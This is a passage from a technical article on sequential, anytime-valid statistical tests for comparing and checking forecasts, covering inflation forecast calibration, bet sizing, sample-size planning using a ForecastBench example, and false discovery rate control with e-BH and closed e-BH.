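Choe and Ramdas also propose a p-value based on the smallest of the subsequences' peaks, which would remove the wait. This p-value can fail because the peaks may come at different times. Suppose that for a year p gains on even days and loses slightly more on odd days, and the pattern then reverses for two years. Both subsequences reach a high peak, although p is never ahead overall.

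The minimum is very conservative in practice. Choe and Ramdas applied the minimum and the average to the rain forecasts for Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich at lead times of two to five days. In 48 comparisons, the minimum never exceeded 2.2 at the end of the record, while the average exceeded 20 in five. Choe and Ramdas left open how to construct a tight confidence sequence for the average score difference at these lead times.

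### Inflation forecasts in three economies

Central banks publish inflation forecasts for several horizons and review them continually. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, tested the calibration of monthly forecasts for the United States (470 evaluation months), Switzerland (305) and the euro area (175), at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The forecasts came from nine models:

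- Three simple benchmarks are a normal distribution around the latest inflation rate (the no-change forecast), a normal distribution around the mean of the last 20 months, and an ensemble made of the last 20 monthly values.
- An autoregressive model predicts the change in inflation from the previous change.
- Three Bayesian vector autoregressions predict about 20 economic series from one another and differ in their prior distributions.
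- A dynamic factor model condenses the many series into a few common factors.
- A distributional random forest weights past inflation rates by how similar conditions were at the time.

Grob and colleagues re-estimated the models every month on the data up to that month. But they used data sets downloaded in 2025, which included revisions that a forecaster at the time would not have seen.

The table compares the highest e-value reached with the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full sample.

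| Region | Model | Months ahead | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Highest e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | Dynamic factor model | 1 | 0.815 | 1.9 × 10⁷ |
| United States | Vector autoregression (Normal–Wishart prior) | 1 | 0.307 | 5.7 × 10³⁰ |
| Euro area | Random forest | 1 | 0.004 | 113 |
| United States | Random forest | 3 | 0.016 | 25 |
| Euro area | No-change | 6 | 0.040 | 3.3 |
| Euro area | 20-month mean | 12 | 0.010 | 5.1 |
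| United States | No-change | 12 | 0.003 | 40 |
| Switzerland | 20-month mean | 12 | 0.004 | 9.3 |

For the euro area dynamic factor model, the e-value stayed near 1 for most of the sample and began to climb steeply in late 2022. Over the full sample, the PITs looked close to uniform, but those from 2022 and 2023 bunched near 0 and 1, so the model's forecast distributions were too narrow during the surge in inflation.

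Not all of the contrast between the two tests comes from sequential testing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is least sensitive near 0 and 1, where PITs cluster when forecasts are too narrow, while a beta bet can gain a great deal there. With a = b = 0.5, a PIT of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, which for a normal forecast is a miss of 6.4 standard deviations, multiplies the capital by about 32,000. A few extreme months can therefore produce an e-value like 10³⁰, and a fixed-sample test against the beta family might have detected the same failures.

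In the lower rows of the table, the classical test rejects at the 5% level but the e-values stay low. At horizons beyond one month, the highest e-values are well below the thresholds of 60, 97 and 135. The formal rule uses the average of the subsequences' peaks, however, which can be somewhat higher. Grob and colleagues attribute much of this to the sequential test's loss of power at long horizons. At 12 months, each euro area subsequence has at most 15 forecasts, and the first ten are used for warm-up, which leaves about five for betting.

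The classical p-values are also less reliable at these horizons. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent PITs, but two 12-month forecasts issued a month apart are exposed to the same economic surprises for eleven months. The 175 euro area months therefore contain much less information than 175 independent observations, and a p-value of 0.010 may overstate the evidence. Neither test establishes whether the 20-month mean is calibrated at 12 months.

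This objection does not apply to the euro area random forest at one month, where the classical test is valid and gives a p-value of 0.004. The e-value reached 113 early on, enough to reject at the 1% level, but was below 1 for most of the sample. With 108 combinations of region, model and horizon, one peak of this size would not be surprising even if every forecast were calibrated. But the low e-values are poor evidence of calibration, because the sequential test left out the 6.3% of this model's PITs that were exactly 0 or 1. The forest produces such a PIT whenever inflation falls outside the range of its past data, because it assigns no probability to those rates.

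The bet failed even more clearly with the ensemble of the last 20 values. In the euro area, 46% of the one-month outcomes had the lowest or highest rank, compared with about 10% expected under calibration, yet the e-value never rose above 1. This may be because inflation stays above its recent range for months and then below it, so a bet fitted to one phase loses heavily when the next begins.

### Why evidence can fall while forecasts stay bad

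The US dynamic factor model shows how this can happen. In the 1990s its one-month forecasts were too wide, and the e-value rose to a peak of 97,000. In the early 2000s the forecasts became too narrow, and the e-value fell. The fitted density still had a hump in the middle, so the analyst was betting against PITs near 0 and 1 just as these became more common.

Such a mismatch can cause large losses. An analyst who bets with a = b = 2 typically loses 19% of the capital per forecast if the forecasts are calibrated, and 62% if the PITs follow the beta density with a = b = 0.5. The evidence can therefore disappear faster when the forecaster makes the opposite mistake than when the forecaster becomes calibrated.

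By the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the fitted density had become U-shaped, which means the forecasts were again too narrow, and this time the e-value rose briefly. From 2010 the model's stated uncertainty seems to have been about right. The e-value's peak of 97,000 still justifies rejecting calibration over the whole record, but its later decline doesn't show when the model improved. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject calibration at the 5% level. Grob and colleagues give its p-value as 0.097 in a table and 0.97 in the text.

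Arnold and colleagues found the same pattern in one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin, one of 22 German weather stations in their study. The e-value passed 10⁷ at the end of 2011 but was close to zero by March 2014. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011, and the histogram for the full period looked nearly uniform. On the island of Helgoland, evidence against the temperature forecasts grew in the first half of each year but not in the second. The forecasts were too low only from January to June. The forecasting method did not correct this bias because it used separate models for April to September and October to March.

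Both studies therefore plot the density the analyst was betting on next to the density of the most recent PITs. If the e-value falls and the recent density is flat, the forecasts have probably improved. If the recent density is tilted or curved in a new direction, the forecasts are miscalibrated in a new way. To detect a recent change, an analyst can also start a new product at a later date, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) does, so that earlier losses don't offset new evidence.

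## Choosing bets and estimating how many forecasts are needed

Anytime-valid tests usually need more data than tests with one planned look, and how much more depends largely on the size of the bets. Every permitted bet keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, but with badly sized bets a test can take years to detect a real advantage.

### How fast the capital grows

Suppose the score differences are independent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the analyst multiplies the capital by 1 + λδ̂_t after each outcome. Over n forecasts, the capital typically grows like exp(gn), where the growth rate g is the expected value of log(1 + λδ̂_t). For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so

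g ≈ λμ − λ²σ²/2.

This approximation leaves out a term in μ², which is tiny when the noise is much larger than the advantage. The growth rate is highest at λ = μ/σ², the mean divided by the variance, where it equals μ²/(2σ²). The capital then takes about 2σ² log(1/α)/μ² forecasts to reach 1/α, so an advantage half as large takes four times as many forecasts to detect.

With a bet k times the ideal size, capital grows at 2k − k² times the maximum rate. Half the ideal bet gives three-quarters of the maximum growth rate, twice the ideal bet gives no growth, and any larger bet makes the capital shrink even though p is better. An analyst who is unsure of the advantage should therefore bet low. An analyst who maximised expected capital instead of its expected logarithm would always place the largest permitted bet, because the expected factor, 1 + λμ, keeps rising with λ, and could lose everything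 on one outcome.

### Planning for a Brier advantage of 0.017

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimate that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. The lead has since shrunk, and by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one-sided p-values from 0.14 to 0.41, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The January gap is still a realistic difference to use in a planning example.

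These estimates assume that both sides answer the same independent questions and that the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. That value is a guess, and doubling it would quadruple every sample size below. The ideal bet is 0.017/0.15², or about 0.76, and the growth rate is about 0.0064 per question. Since log 20 is about 3.0, the capital reaches 20 after roughly 470 questions.

A fixed-sample 95% interval has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.15/√n, which falls to the true gap of 0.017 at about 300 questions. The interval then excludes zero only if the observed gap is at least as large as the true one. That happens about half the time, so a plan for 300 questions has only a 50% chance of detecting the gap. The figure of 470 questions is also an average. We can estimate the chance of detection by treating the log capital as a random walk with normal steps of mean g and variance 2g.

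| Chance of detecting the gap | Fixed sample, one-sided | Anytime-valid, threshold 20 | Fixed sample, two-sided | Anytime-valid, threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 210 | 350 | 300 | 450 |
| 80% | 480 | 670 | 610 | 810 |
| 90% | 670 | 930 | 820 | 1,100 |

For an 80% or 90% chance of detecting a gap, the anytime-valid test needs a maximum of 1.3 to 1.4 times as many questions as a fixed-sample test, even with the ideal bet. But it often stops long before that maximum. An analyst willing to continue to 930 questions has the same 90% chance of detection as one who commits to 670, but stops after fewer than 470 on average if the gap is real.

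This test can't be run on the published ForecastBench scores. Bastani and colleagues explain that the original superforecaster sample and the latest models have no questions in common, so the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty instead of pairing them. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which could supply paired forecasts. By then the gap may be too small to detect in any reasonable time, since a gap of 0.005 would take about 5,400 questions with the ideal bet.

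*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the platform's own scale, with a p-value of 0.935. With the same average lead and noise, the tournament would have needed nearly 600 times as many questions for a significant result.

### Fixed bets, mixtures and learned bets

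The ideal bet depends on the advantage the analyst is trying to establish. The next table shows roughly how many questions it takes for the capital to reach 20 for three true gaps, again with a standard deviation of 0.15. In the last column, the analyst splits the starting capital equally between the two bets.

| True gap | Bet of 0.76 | Bet of 0.38 | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0085 | No growth | 1,870 | 2,280 |
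| 0.017 | 470 | 620 | 520 |
| 0.034 | 160 | 270 | 180 |

Splitting the capital among several bets never does better than the best single bet in hindsight, but it avoids putting everything on the worst one. The mixture's capital is always at least the best bet's starting share times that bet's growth. With five equal shares, its log capital is therefore at most log 5, or 1.6, below what the best bet alone would have reached. Making up a difference of 1.6 takes about 250 extra questions if one of the five bets is ideal for a gap of 0.017. The normal and gamma mixtures described earlier extend the same idea to a continuous range of bets.

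The analyst can also estimate the mean and variance from past scores and bet accordingly, but this works poorly at first. After 100 questions in the planning example, the standard error of the average difference is 0.015, almost as large as the gap, so the early bets mostly reflect noise. Learned bets also test only the strong null, because they change over time.

Durand and Wintenberger (2025), in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*, simulated two forecasters of a yes-or-no event. One used the last four values of the underlying series, and the other used the same values except the most recent. Each comparison ran for up to 1,000 rounds and was repeated 500 times. Henzi and Ziegel's method sets the bet by assuming that the true probability is a weighted average of the two forecasts. The method rejected the null hypothesis fastest when all the weight was on the better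 forecaster, whose forecasts matched the true probabilities in this simulation. It had no power once the worse forecaster's weight reached one half, because under the probability assumed at equal weights, both forecasters have the same expected Brier score and neither is worth betting on.

A mixture over the weights avoided this failure. So did two strategies that needed no guess about the truth, one that adjusted its bets to past scores and one that always bet λ = 0.5. Both took about as long to reject as the mixture. The fixed bet's success makes sense if 0.5 is not far from the ideal size. In the ForecastBench example, a bet of 0.5 would achieve 89% of the maximum growth and need about 530 questions. However, the simulation covers only one kind of forecasting problem, and Durand and Wintenberger found no conclusive ranking of the betting strategies across their wider experiments.

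The formula for the capital can matter more than how the analyst chooses the bet. For the planning example, we can compare the product of factors 1 + λδ̂_t with the two exponential processes from the earlier section on average score differences, using the best fixed bet for each and a range of ±1.

| Capital process | Best bet | Growth per question | Questions to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 1 + λδ̂_t | 0.76 | 0.0064 | 470 |
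| Empirical Bernstein | 0.30 | 0.0033 | 900 |
| Hoeffding-style | 0.017 | 0.00014 | 20,700 |

The empirical Bernstein process is convenient, but it penalizes large bets more heavily. Using the narrower range that the two forecasts imply would reduce the difference. The Hoeffding-style process needs far too many forecasts to be useful here.

### Correlated questions

One surprise can affect the outcomes of several questions about the same election. Suppose questions come in groups of m that resolve together, each score difference has variance σ², and any two differences in a group have correlation κ. The analyst can then place a single bet on the group's average difference, which has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)κ)/m. Compared with independent questions, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)κ.

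For groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The fixed-sample test then needs about 570 questions instead of 300, and the anytime-valid test about 900 instead of 470. The ideal bet on a group's average is about 4, so the analyst can place it only if the forecasts rule out an average loss of more than 0.25. Adding questions to each group eventually stops helping, because the shared surprise doesn't average out. With a correlation of 0.1, the comparison needs at least roughly 50 groups, however large they are.

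If each question resolves before the forecasters answer the next, the analyst can still bet on every question separately. The error guarantee still holds, and with a fixed bet the log capital grows at the same average rate. But lucky and unlucky outcomes come in runs, so the detection time varies more and the analyst should allow for a larger maximum.

### The chance of missing a real advantage

A high growth rate does not by itself make early detection likely. Suppose a bet multiplies the capital by e¹⁰⁰ with probability 1/1,000 and by 0.99 otherwise. Its growth rate is about 0.09, which suggests rejection after 33 rounds, but there is a 97% chance that the test will not have rejected by then. *Type-II Error Bounds for Test Supermartingales from Lower-Tail Hypotheses* (Forré, 2026) shows that no growth rate, however high, limits the chance of a missed detection without an assumption about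 how badly a single bet can fail. In the ForecastBench example, recovering from one loss of 99% of the capital would take about 720 questions.

Forré derives bounds under several such assumptions. If the lower tail of each log factor is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with variance v, the chance of not having rejected by forecast n is at most

exp(−(gn − log(1/α))²/(2vn)),

once gn exceeds log(1/α). With v = 2g, as in the planning example, this bound falls to 20% at about 1,800 questions, compared with the 670 given by the random-walk estimate. The bound is a theorem and does not depend on any simulation design, but it is too cautious for choosing a sample size. Its main practical lesson is to limit the stake, which guarantees that no single loss is catastrophic.

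### How much power do fixed-sample tests gain?

Choe and Ramdas suggested, based on an experiment with 10,000 forecasts, that their methods did not need larger samples than the classical tests. Kulane (2023) tested this claim in a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Assessing the Benefits of Save Anytime-Valid Inference for Macroeconomic Data*. The thesis used at most 600 forecasts, because 10,000 quarterly forecasts would take 2,500 years, and 1,000 simulated samples per experiment. When one forecaster had a constant Brier advantage of 0.05, the Diebold–Mariano test needed about 200 forecasts for high power, and the empirical Bernstein confidence sequence needed close to 500. When the outcomes were autocorrelated, the confidence sequence needed 600 forecasts in one setting where the classical tests needed fewer than 200.

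The thesis also tested an advantage that began partway through the record. The Diebold–Mariano test detected it after 48 to 72 further forecasts, and the confidence sequence after 160 to 200. This comparison favors the Diebold–Mariano test, because an analyst who doesn't know when the change will come has to keep checking, which raises that test's false alarm rate. In a separate experiment with no average advantage, checking every four forecasts raised the rate to 27%. The confidence sequence gave no false alarms, which suggests that it was stricter than necessary.

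Coelho found a similar ratio in separate simulations of interval forecasts, although a master's thesis is weak support for a precise figure. The empirical Bernstein sequence needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many rounds to match the power of the Diebold–Mariano test. Coelho attributes a factor of about 1.9 to the finite-sample guarantee. The threshold on the log scale is log(2/0.05), or 3.7, for the sequence and 1.96²/2, or 1.9, for a normal approximation. An exact bound of this kind would need nearly as much data even with a single planned look, so only part of the extra data is needed for the freedom to stop at any time.

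*Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) argues that anytime validity need not reduce power if the analyst fixes a maximum sample size N. At each step, the analyst computes the probability that the planned test will reject at N, given the data so far and assuming that the null is true. Dividing this probability by α gives a test martingale that starts at 1 and ends at either 1/α or zero, so at N it agrees with the planned test. In an example with 100 normal observations, the ordinary z-test had 91% power. A likelihood-ratio bet had 79% power if the analyst knew the true effect and 47% if the analyst had to learn it, so most of the lost power came from not knowing the effect.

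Before N, the probability of an eventual rejection can come very close to 1 without reaching it, so Koning and van Meer's martingale formally rejects only at N. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, reject as soon as this probability passes a threshold, and make the final test slightly stricter to compensate. In their simulation of a normal mean, this method had 91% power with at most 510 observations, the fixed-sample test had 90%, and an e-process had 44%. By the random-walk estimate above, an e-process with a bet sized for the true effect would have had about 80% power, so e-processes do not in general lose as much power as the 44% suggests.

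Both methods require the distribution of the final statistic under the null. The hypothesis that p is no better than q on average doesn't determine this distribution, because it allows any pattern of outcomes and any variance. For forecast scores, the analyst would usually have to rely on a normal approximation, which would make the guarantee only approximate.

### When to use a fixed-sample or group-sequential test

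A fixed-sample test is the better choice when all the outcomes arrive by a known date and nobody will act on the comparison before then. For example, a tournament that publishes its scores once, after the last question resolves, doesn't benefit from a test that allows earlier looks. A fixed-sample test is also better for an archive of old forecasts, provided that the analyst didn't choose the end date after seeing the scores.

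If a sponsor wants to review the results at a few planned dates, a group-sequential design needs far fewer questions than a fully anytime-valid one. With the two-look design described earlier, the two-sided ForecastBench plan needs at most 620 questions for 80% power, up from about 610. The analyst must set the maximum sample size and the rule for the early looks before the data arrive.

Both kinds of test usually rely on a normal approximation, which fails when the scores depend on rare events. In Coelho's simulations of two equally good forecasters, the Diebold–Mariano test wrongly favoured the one with narrower 99% intervals in 12% to 19% of 250-round runs, instead of the nominal 2.5%. The rate was more than twice the nominal rate whenever the expected number of misses was below 25. Using bootstrap critical values removed most of the bias.

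Anytime-valid tests are worth using despite their drawbacks when a comparison has no natural end or when people will react to early results. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment has an interest in superforecasters' reputation, but such reversals are expected when the differences are small.

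Stopping early can also offset some of the extra data needed when the advantage is larger than planned. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents choose between profiles with varying features. When the true effect was 25% larger than the one used to plan the sample, anytime-valid stopping saved more than 20% of the planned sample on average. The delay may still be too long for quarterly economic forecasts, because the roughly 100 additional forecasts that Kulane's confidence sequence needed to detect a change would take 25 years to collect.

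## Averaging many tests to limit false discoveries

Comparing ten tournament entrants with a benchmark means testing ten null hypotheses, one for each entrant, on the same outcomes. Averaging the evidence from these tests is valid however the entrants' results depend on one another, and false discovery rate control with e-values relies on this. A recent method for choosing between two forecasters also uses an average, but for a narrower purpose.

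### A ratio of scores with two boundaries

Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, combine the score differences into a ratio,

C_n = exp(δ̂_1 + … + δ̂_n).

The analyst chooses p as soon as C_n reaches an upper boundary, chooses q as soon as it falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next outcome. Under weak conditions, C_n eventually leaves the region between the boundaries with probability one. If the data run out first, the analyst can choose p when C_n is above 1 and q when it is below, but this raises the error rates noticeably.

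The design comes from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of the 1940s, which decides between two fully specified models by following their likelihood ratio. Under the logarithmic score, C_n is that ratio. If p is 70% and q is 50%, C_n is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 when the event happens and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 when it doesn't, and the expected value of this factor is 1 if q is right. Wald's approximate boundaries, (1 − β)/β and β/(1 − β), keep the chance of a wrong choice near β in either direction. For β = 0.1 they are 9 and 1/9. In the earlier eight-day record the Brier differences sum to 0.48, so C_8 is 1.62, which is between the boundaries, and the analyst keeps waiting.

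For other scores, C_n is not a likelihood ratio, and the guarantee requires more than q being at least as good as p. Frazier and Poskitt assume that each factor exp(δ̂_t) has an expected value of at most 1, given what was known before. This condition is stronger than δ_t ≤ 0. For example, if the Brier difference is +0.16 when the event happens and −0.24 when it doesn't, q is the better forecaster whenever the event's probability is below 0.6, but the expected factor is at most 1 only for probabilities below about 0.55.

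Raising C_n to a power ω, which Frazier and Poskitt call a learning rate, covers cases in between. The result is a generalised e-value, meaning it is an e-value only if ω is below a limit that depends on the unknown distribution of the scores. They suggest comparing several values of ω on the training data and averaging over them if the results look alike. Their experiments use 1/4, 1/2 and 1. But the limit shrinks to zero as the forecasters become equally good. At an event probability of 0.59, it is about 0.21, so all three values are too large. By Wald's approximation, an analyst who used C_n with boundaries of 9 and 1/9 at this probability would wrongly choose p about 39% of the time. The exponential e-process for the weak null avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty for the variance of the scores.

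The choice of units can also change the decision. If the score is a squared error, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every score difference by 3.24.

For each of several comparisons, Frazier and Poskitt simulated 1,000 series, fitted the models to the first 500 observations of each series and forecast the other 500. They treated one method as a benchmark and recorded how often each test chose the rival. The ratio scheme used only the last 100 periods, while the Diebold–Mariano test used all 500.

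| Benchmark and rival | Score | Benchmark better: ratio | Benchmark better: Diebold–Mariano | Rival better: ratio | Rival better: Diebold–Mariano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, autoregression | Squared error | 1.0% | 0.3% | 95% | 81% |
| Random walk, autoregression | Logarithmic | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal weights, fitted weights | Squared error | 5.0% | 2.0% | 47% | 46% |

In a further comparison the two models forecast almost equally well, so a test should seldom choose the rival. The ratio scheme did so in at most 5% of runs, while the Diebold–Mariano test did so in 20% of runs in one setting. The scheme's error rates stayed below the intended 11% throughout. (The paper gives the boundary as about 11.11, although its formula yields 9.) The scheme had clearly higher power in only one comparison, where it reached 95% against 81% for the Diebold–Mariano test. But the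 Diebold–Mariano test's actual false alarm rate there was 0.3%, far below its nominal 10%, so more accurate cutoffs might have closed part of the gap.

### An average over time

Frazier and Poskitt warn that testing many hypotheses with an e-process does not by itself control the false discovery rate. In their remedy, they still compare a single pair of forecasters, but treat "q is at least as good as p" at each of N steps as a separate hypothesis, so each outcome adds a hypothesis. They then sort C_1, …, C_N from smallest to largest, multiply the jth smallest by j/N, and average the results.

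If N is fixed and all N hypotheses are true, the theorem bounds the chance that the average reaches 1/α by α. The published proof treats each sorted value as having an expected value of at most 1, which can fail for the largest, as it did earlier for the highest capital so far. The theorem still holds because no multiplier exceeds 1, so its average is never larger than the plain average of the N e-values.

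If the analyst picks N by watching the data, the average need not be an e-value. Suppose the capital doubles with each head of a fair coin and drops to zero at the first tail. An analyst who stops at the first tail, on toss n, reports a weighted average of (n − 1)2ⁿ/n². The first tail lands on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so that case adds (n − 1)/n² to the expected value, and the sum of these terms exceeds 1 once n reaches 7.

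Averaging C_n over time still controls the false alarm rate, because the average never exceeds the highest C_n so far, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that this maximum reaches a given threshold under the null. But the average also cannot reach a threshold before C_n does, so for a given ω, averaging over time can only delay the decision.

The paper first describes the FDR as the expected proportion of falsely rejected hypotheses, which is roughly the standard definition, but then equates it with the probability of choosing p when q is at least as good. The two agree only if every hypothesis in the collection is true. When some are false, the theorem guarantees nothing about the true ones, and the average doesn't produce a list of rejected steps, so no one could calculate what share of the rejections is false.

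Such a list would also be hard to get from these values. C_n accumulates evidence from all steps up to n, so it is an e-value only if the hypotheses for steps 1 to n are all true. If p was better for 99 steps and q is better at step 100, C_100 can be huge even though the hypothesis for step 100 is true. Controlling the FDR requires a separate e-value for each hypothesis, such as one for each forecaster in a tournament.

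### Averages need no assumptions, products do

Let E_1, …, E_K be e-values for the same null, and let w_1, …, w_K be nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and do not depend on the data. Under the null, the weighted average has expected value

w_1 × E[E_1] + … + w_K × E[E_K] ≤ w_1 + … + w_K = 1.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent, so the average of any set of e-values is also an e-value. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) points out that ordinary reject-or-not decisions lack this property. In e-value form, a test at the 5% level has the value 20 if it rejects and 0 otherwise. If one test rejects and another doesn't, their average is 10, which is a valid e-value but doesn't correspond to either decision.

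The product of several e-values may not be a valid e-value, because its expected value under the null hypothesis can exceed 1. Suppose two entrants submit identical forecasts and so have the same e-value, which is 2 or 0 with equal probability under the null. Their average is also 2 or 0, with expected value 1, but their product is 4 or 0, with expected value 2.

A product is valid if the e-values are independent, or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the ones before it, as successive bets do. It can then be far more powerful than an average. Five independent e-values of 4 have a product of 1,024 but an average of 4. However, a single zero makes the whole product zero. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) describes a compromise that multiplies the e-values within every subset of a given size and averages the results. For the values 4, 4 and 0, the product is 0 and the average is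 2.7, while the average of the three pairwise products is 5.3.

Without such assumptions, the plain average is essentially the best rule that treats all e-values alike. Vovk and Wang prove this by shuffling the e-values. Suppose a rule turned the e-values 10 and 2 into 8, although their average is 6. Suppose also that the analyst sees 10 and 2 in random order with probability 1/6, and two zeros otherwise. Each input has an expected value of 6/6 = 1, so both are e-values, but the output has an expected value of at least 8/6, so the rule is invalid. P-values, by contrast, are simple to combine when independent and difficult to combine under arbitrary dependence, according to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020).

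Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give an example where multiplying and averaging e-values are both useful. A researcher wants to find skilled traders, and the null for each trader is that the expected ratio of payoff to investment is at most 1 every month, given the past. Because this bound holds given the past, the product of one trader's monthly ratios is an e-value. But the traders all react to the same market, in ways nobody can model fully, so a product across traders may not be an e-value. The same problem arises with forecasters who answer the same questions.

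### What a large average establishes

The global null is the hypothesis that every null hypothesis in the collection is true. Under it, each e-value is valid, so their average is too. Rejecting the global null when the average reaches 1/α therefore gives a false alarm with probability at most α. Wang (2022) notes in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* that this false alarm rate is also the FDR when every null is true.

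Suppose four of ten forecasters have e-values of 120, 55, 40 and 20, and the other six each have an e-value of 0.5. The average is 23.8, which exceeds the threshold of 10 at α = 0.1, so the analyst can reject the global null and conclude that at least one forecaster beats the benchmark.

The average e-value does not show which forecaster is skilled. If one forecaster has an e-value of 120 and the other nine each have 0.5, the average is 12.45. An analyst who then declared all ten forecasters skilled could be wrong about nine of them, a false discovery proportion of 90%.

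### The e-BH procedure

To find out which hypotheses to reject, consider what each mistake costs. If an analyst rejects R hypotheses, every true null among them adds 1/R to the FDP. The analyst can require each rejected hypothesis to have an e-value e_k large enough to cover this cost:

1/R ≤ α × e_k/K, or equivalently e_k ≥ K/(αR).

In the e-BH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas introduced, the analyst sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(αk), and rejects the top k hypotheses. Here K is the number of hypotheses and α is the target false discovery rate.

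The requirement also gives the proof. The FDP is the sum of 1/R over the true nulls that the analyst rejected. Replacing each 1/R by its upper bound, and then including the true nulls that the analyst did not reject, gives

FDP ≤ (α/K) × (sum of the e-values of all true nulls).

Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1. If there are K_0 true nulls, the FDR is therefore at most αK_0/K, which is at most α. Like the result for the average, this bound holds however the e-values depend on one another.

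In the example, K/(αk) is 100/k.

| Rank k | E-value | Threshold 100/k | Meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | No |

The remaining ranks fail as well, so e-BH rejects three hypotheses. A Bonferroni correction would require each e-value to be at least 100 and would reject only one hypothesis. The order of the checks doesn't matter. If the largest e-value were 90 instead of 120, it would miss the first threshold, but e-BH would still reject all three because each is above 33.3.

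The FDP can still exceed α in any one tournament. If the forecaster with an e-value of 40 and the six with e-values of 0.5 were all no better than the benchmark, the FDP would be 1/3 and its bound would be 0.01 × 43 = 0.43.

Replacing 1/e_k with a p-value in the same rule gives the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Its guarantee covers independent p-values and some forms of positive dependence. Under arbitrary dependence, the bound on its FDR grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.9 for ten hypotheses and 5.9 for 200. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction divides α by this factor, and e-BH does not need it. If the analyst can compute good p-values and has reason to believe the guarantee covers their dependence, Benjamini–Hochberg will usually make more discoveries than e-BH.

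Adding forecasters raises the e-value threshold, but the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of that threshold. Suppose 20 of 200 entrants have the advantage from the earlier planning example, a Brier gap of 0.017 with a growth rate of 0.0064 per question. At α = 0.05, each of the 20 needs an e-value of 200/(0.05 × 20) = 200 for e-BH to reject all 20 nulls. This typically takes about 830 questions, compared with 470 for testing one entrant alone and 1,300 with a Bonferroni correction.

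Wang and Ramdas also show that if the expected value of each e-value under its null can be as high as 1.1 instead of 1, the FDR limit rises by at most 10%. When the null distribution of an e-value is known, the analyst can often multiply the e-value by a "boosting" factor, because e-BH only compares e-values with the thresholds K/k and ignores any excess. Factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in their stylised examples. Boosting helps less in forecast comparisons, because the factor must be safe for every distribution in the null, and these nulls contain many distributions.

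### Checking every subset

The FDR of e-BH is at most αK_0/K, so when many null hypotheses are false, the procedure uses only part of the permitted FDR. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) recovered the unused part with closed e-BH. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) merged this work with a parallel project.

The closure principle deals with the analyst's ignorance about which nulls are true by considering every possibility. For a proposed set R of rejections and any subset A of the hypotheses, the analyst supposes that A contains exactly the true nulls. The FDP would then be the share of R that lies in A. The analyst accepts R only if, for every A,

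average e-value in A ≥ (share of R that lies in A)/α.

One of these subsets is the unknown set of true nulls. For that subset, the condition ensures that the FDP is at most α times an average of valid e-values. This average has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α.

Ten hypotheses have 1,023 nonempty subsets, but the analyst doesn't need to check them all. To test whether all four leading hypotheses can go into R, the analyst checks only the subset with the lowest average e-value for each m from 1 to 4, where m is the number of leading hypotheses in the subset. That subset contains the m smallest of the four leading e-values and all six values of 0.5, which lower the average.

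| Supposed true nulls | Average e-value | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and the six weak ones | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 20, 40 and the six weak ones | 7.9 | 5 |
| 20, 40, 55 and the six weak ones | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| All ten | 23.8 | 10 |

Every average is high enough, so closed e-BH rejects four hypotheses, while e-BH rejects only three. It can't reject five, because the fifth hypothesis has an e-value of 0.5 and would need one of at least 2 on its own.

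Closed e-BH makes the extra rejection because it uses a smaller divisor. To allow four rejections, e-BH divides the e-value of 20 by all ten hypotheses, which gives 2, below the required 2.5. Closed e-BH divides by the number of supposed true nulls, which is at most seven in a subset that contains this hypothesis and none of the other three. That gives at least 2.86. The difference can decide whether there are any discoveries at all. With e-values of 60, 45 and eight zeros, closed e-BH rejects two hypotheses, while e-BH rejects none.

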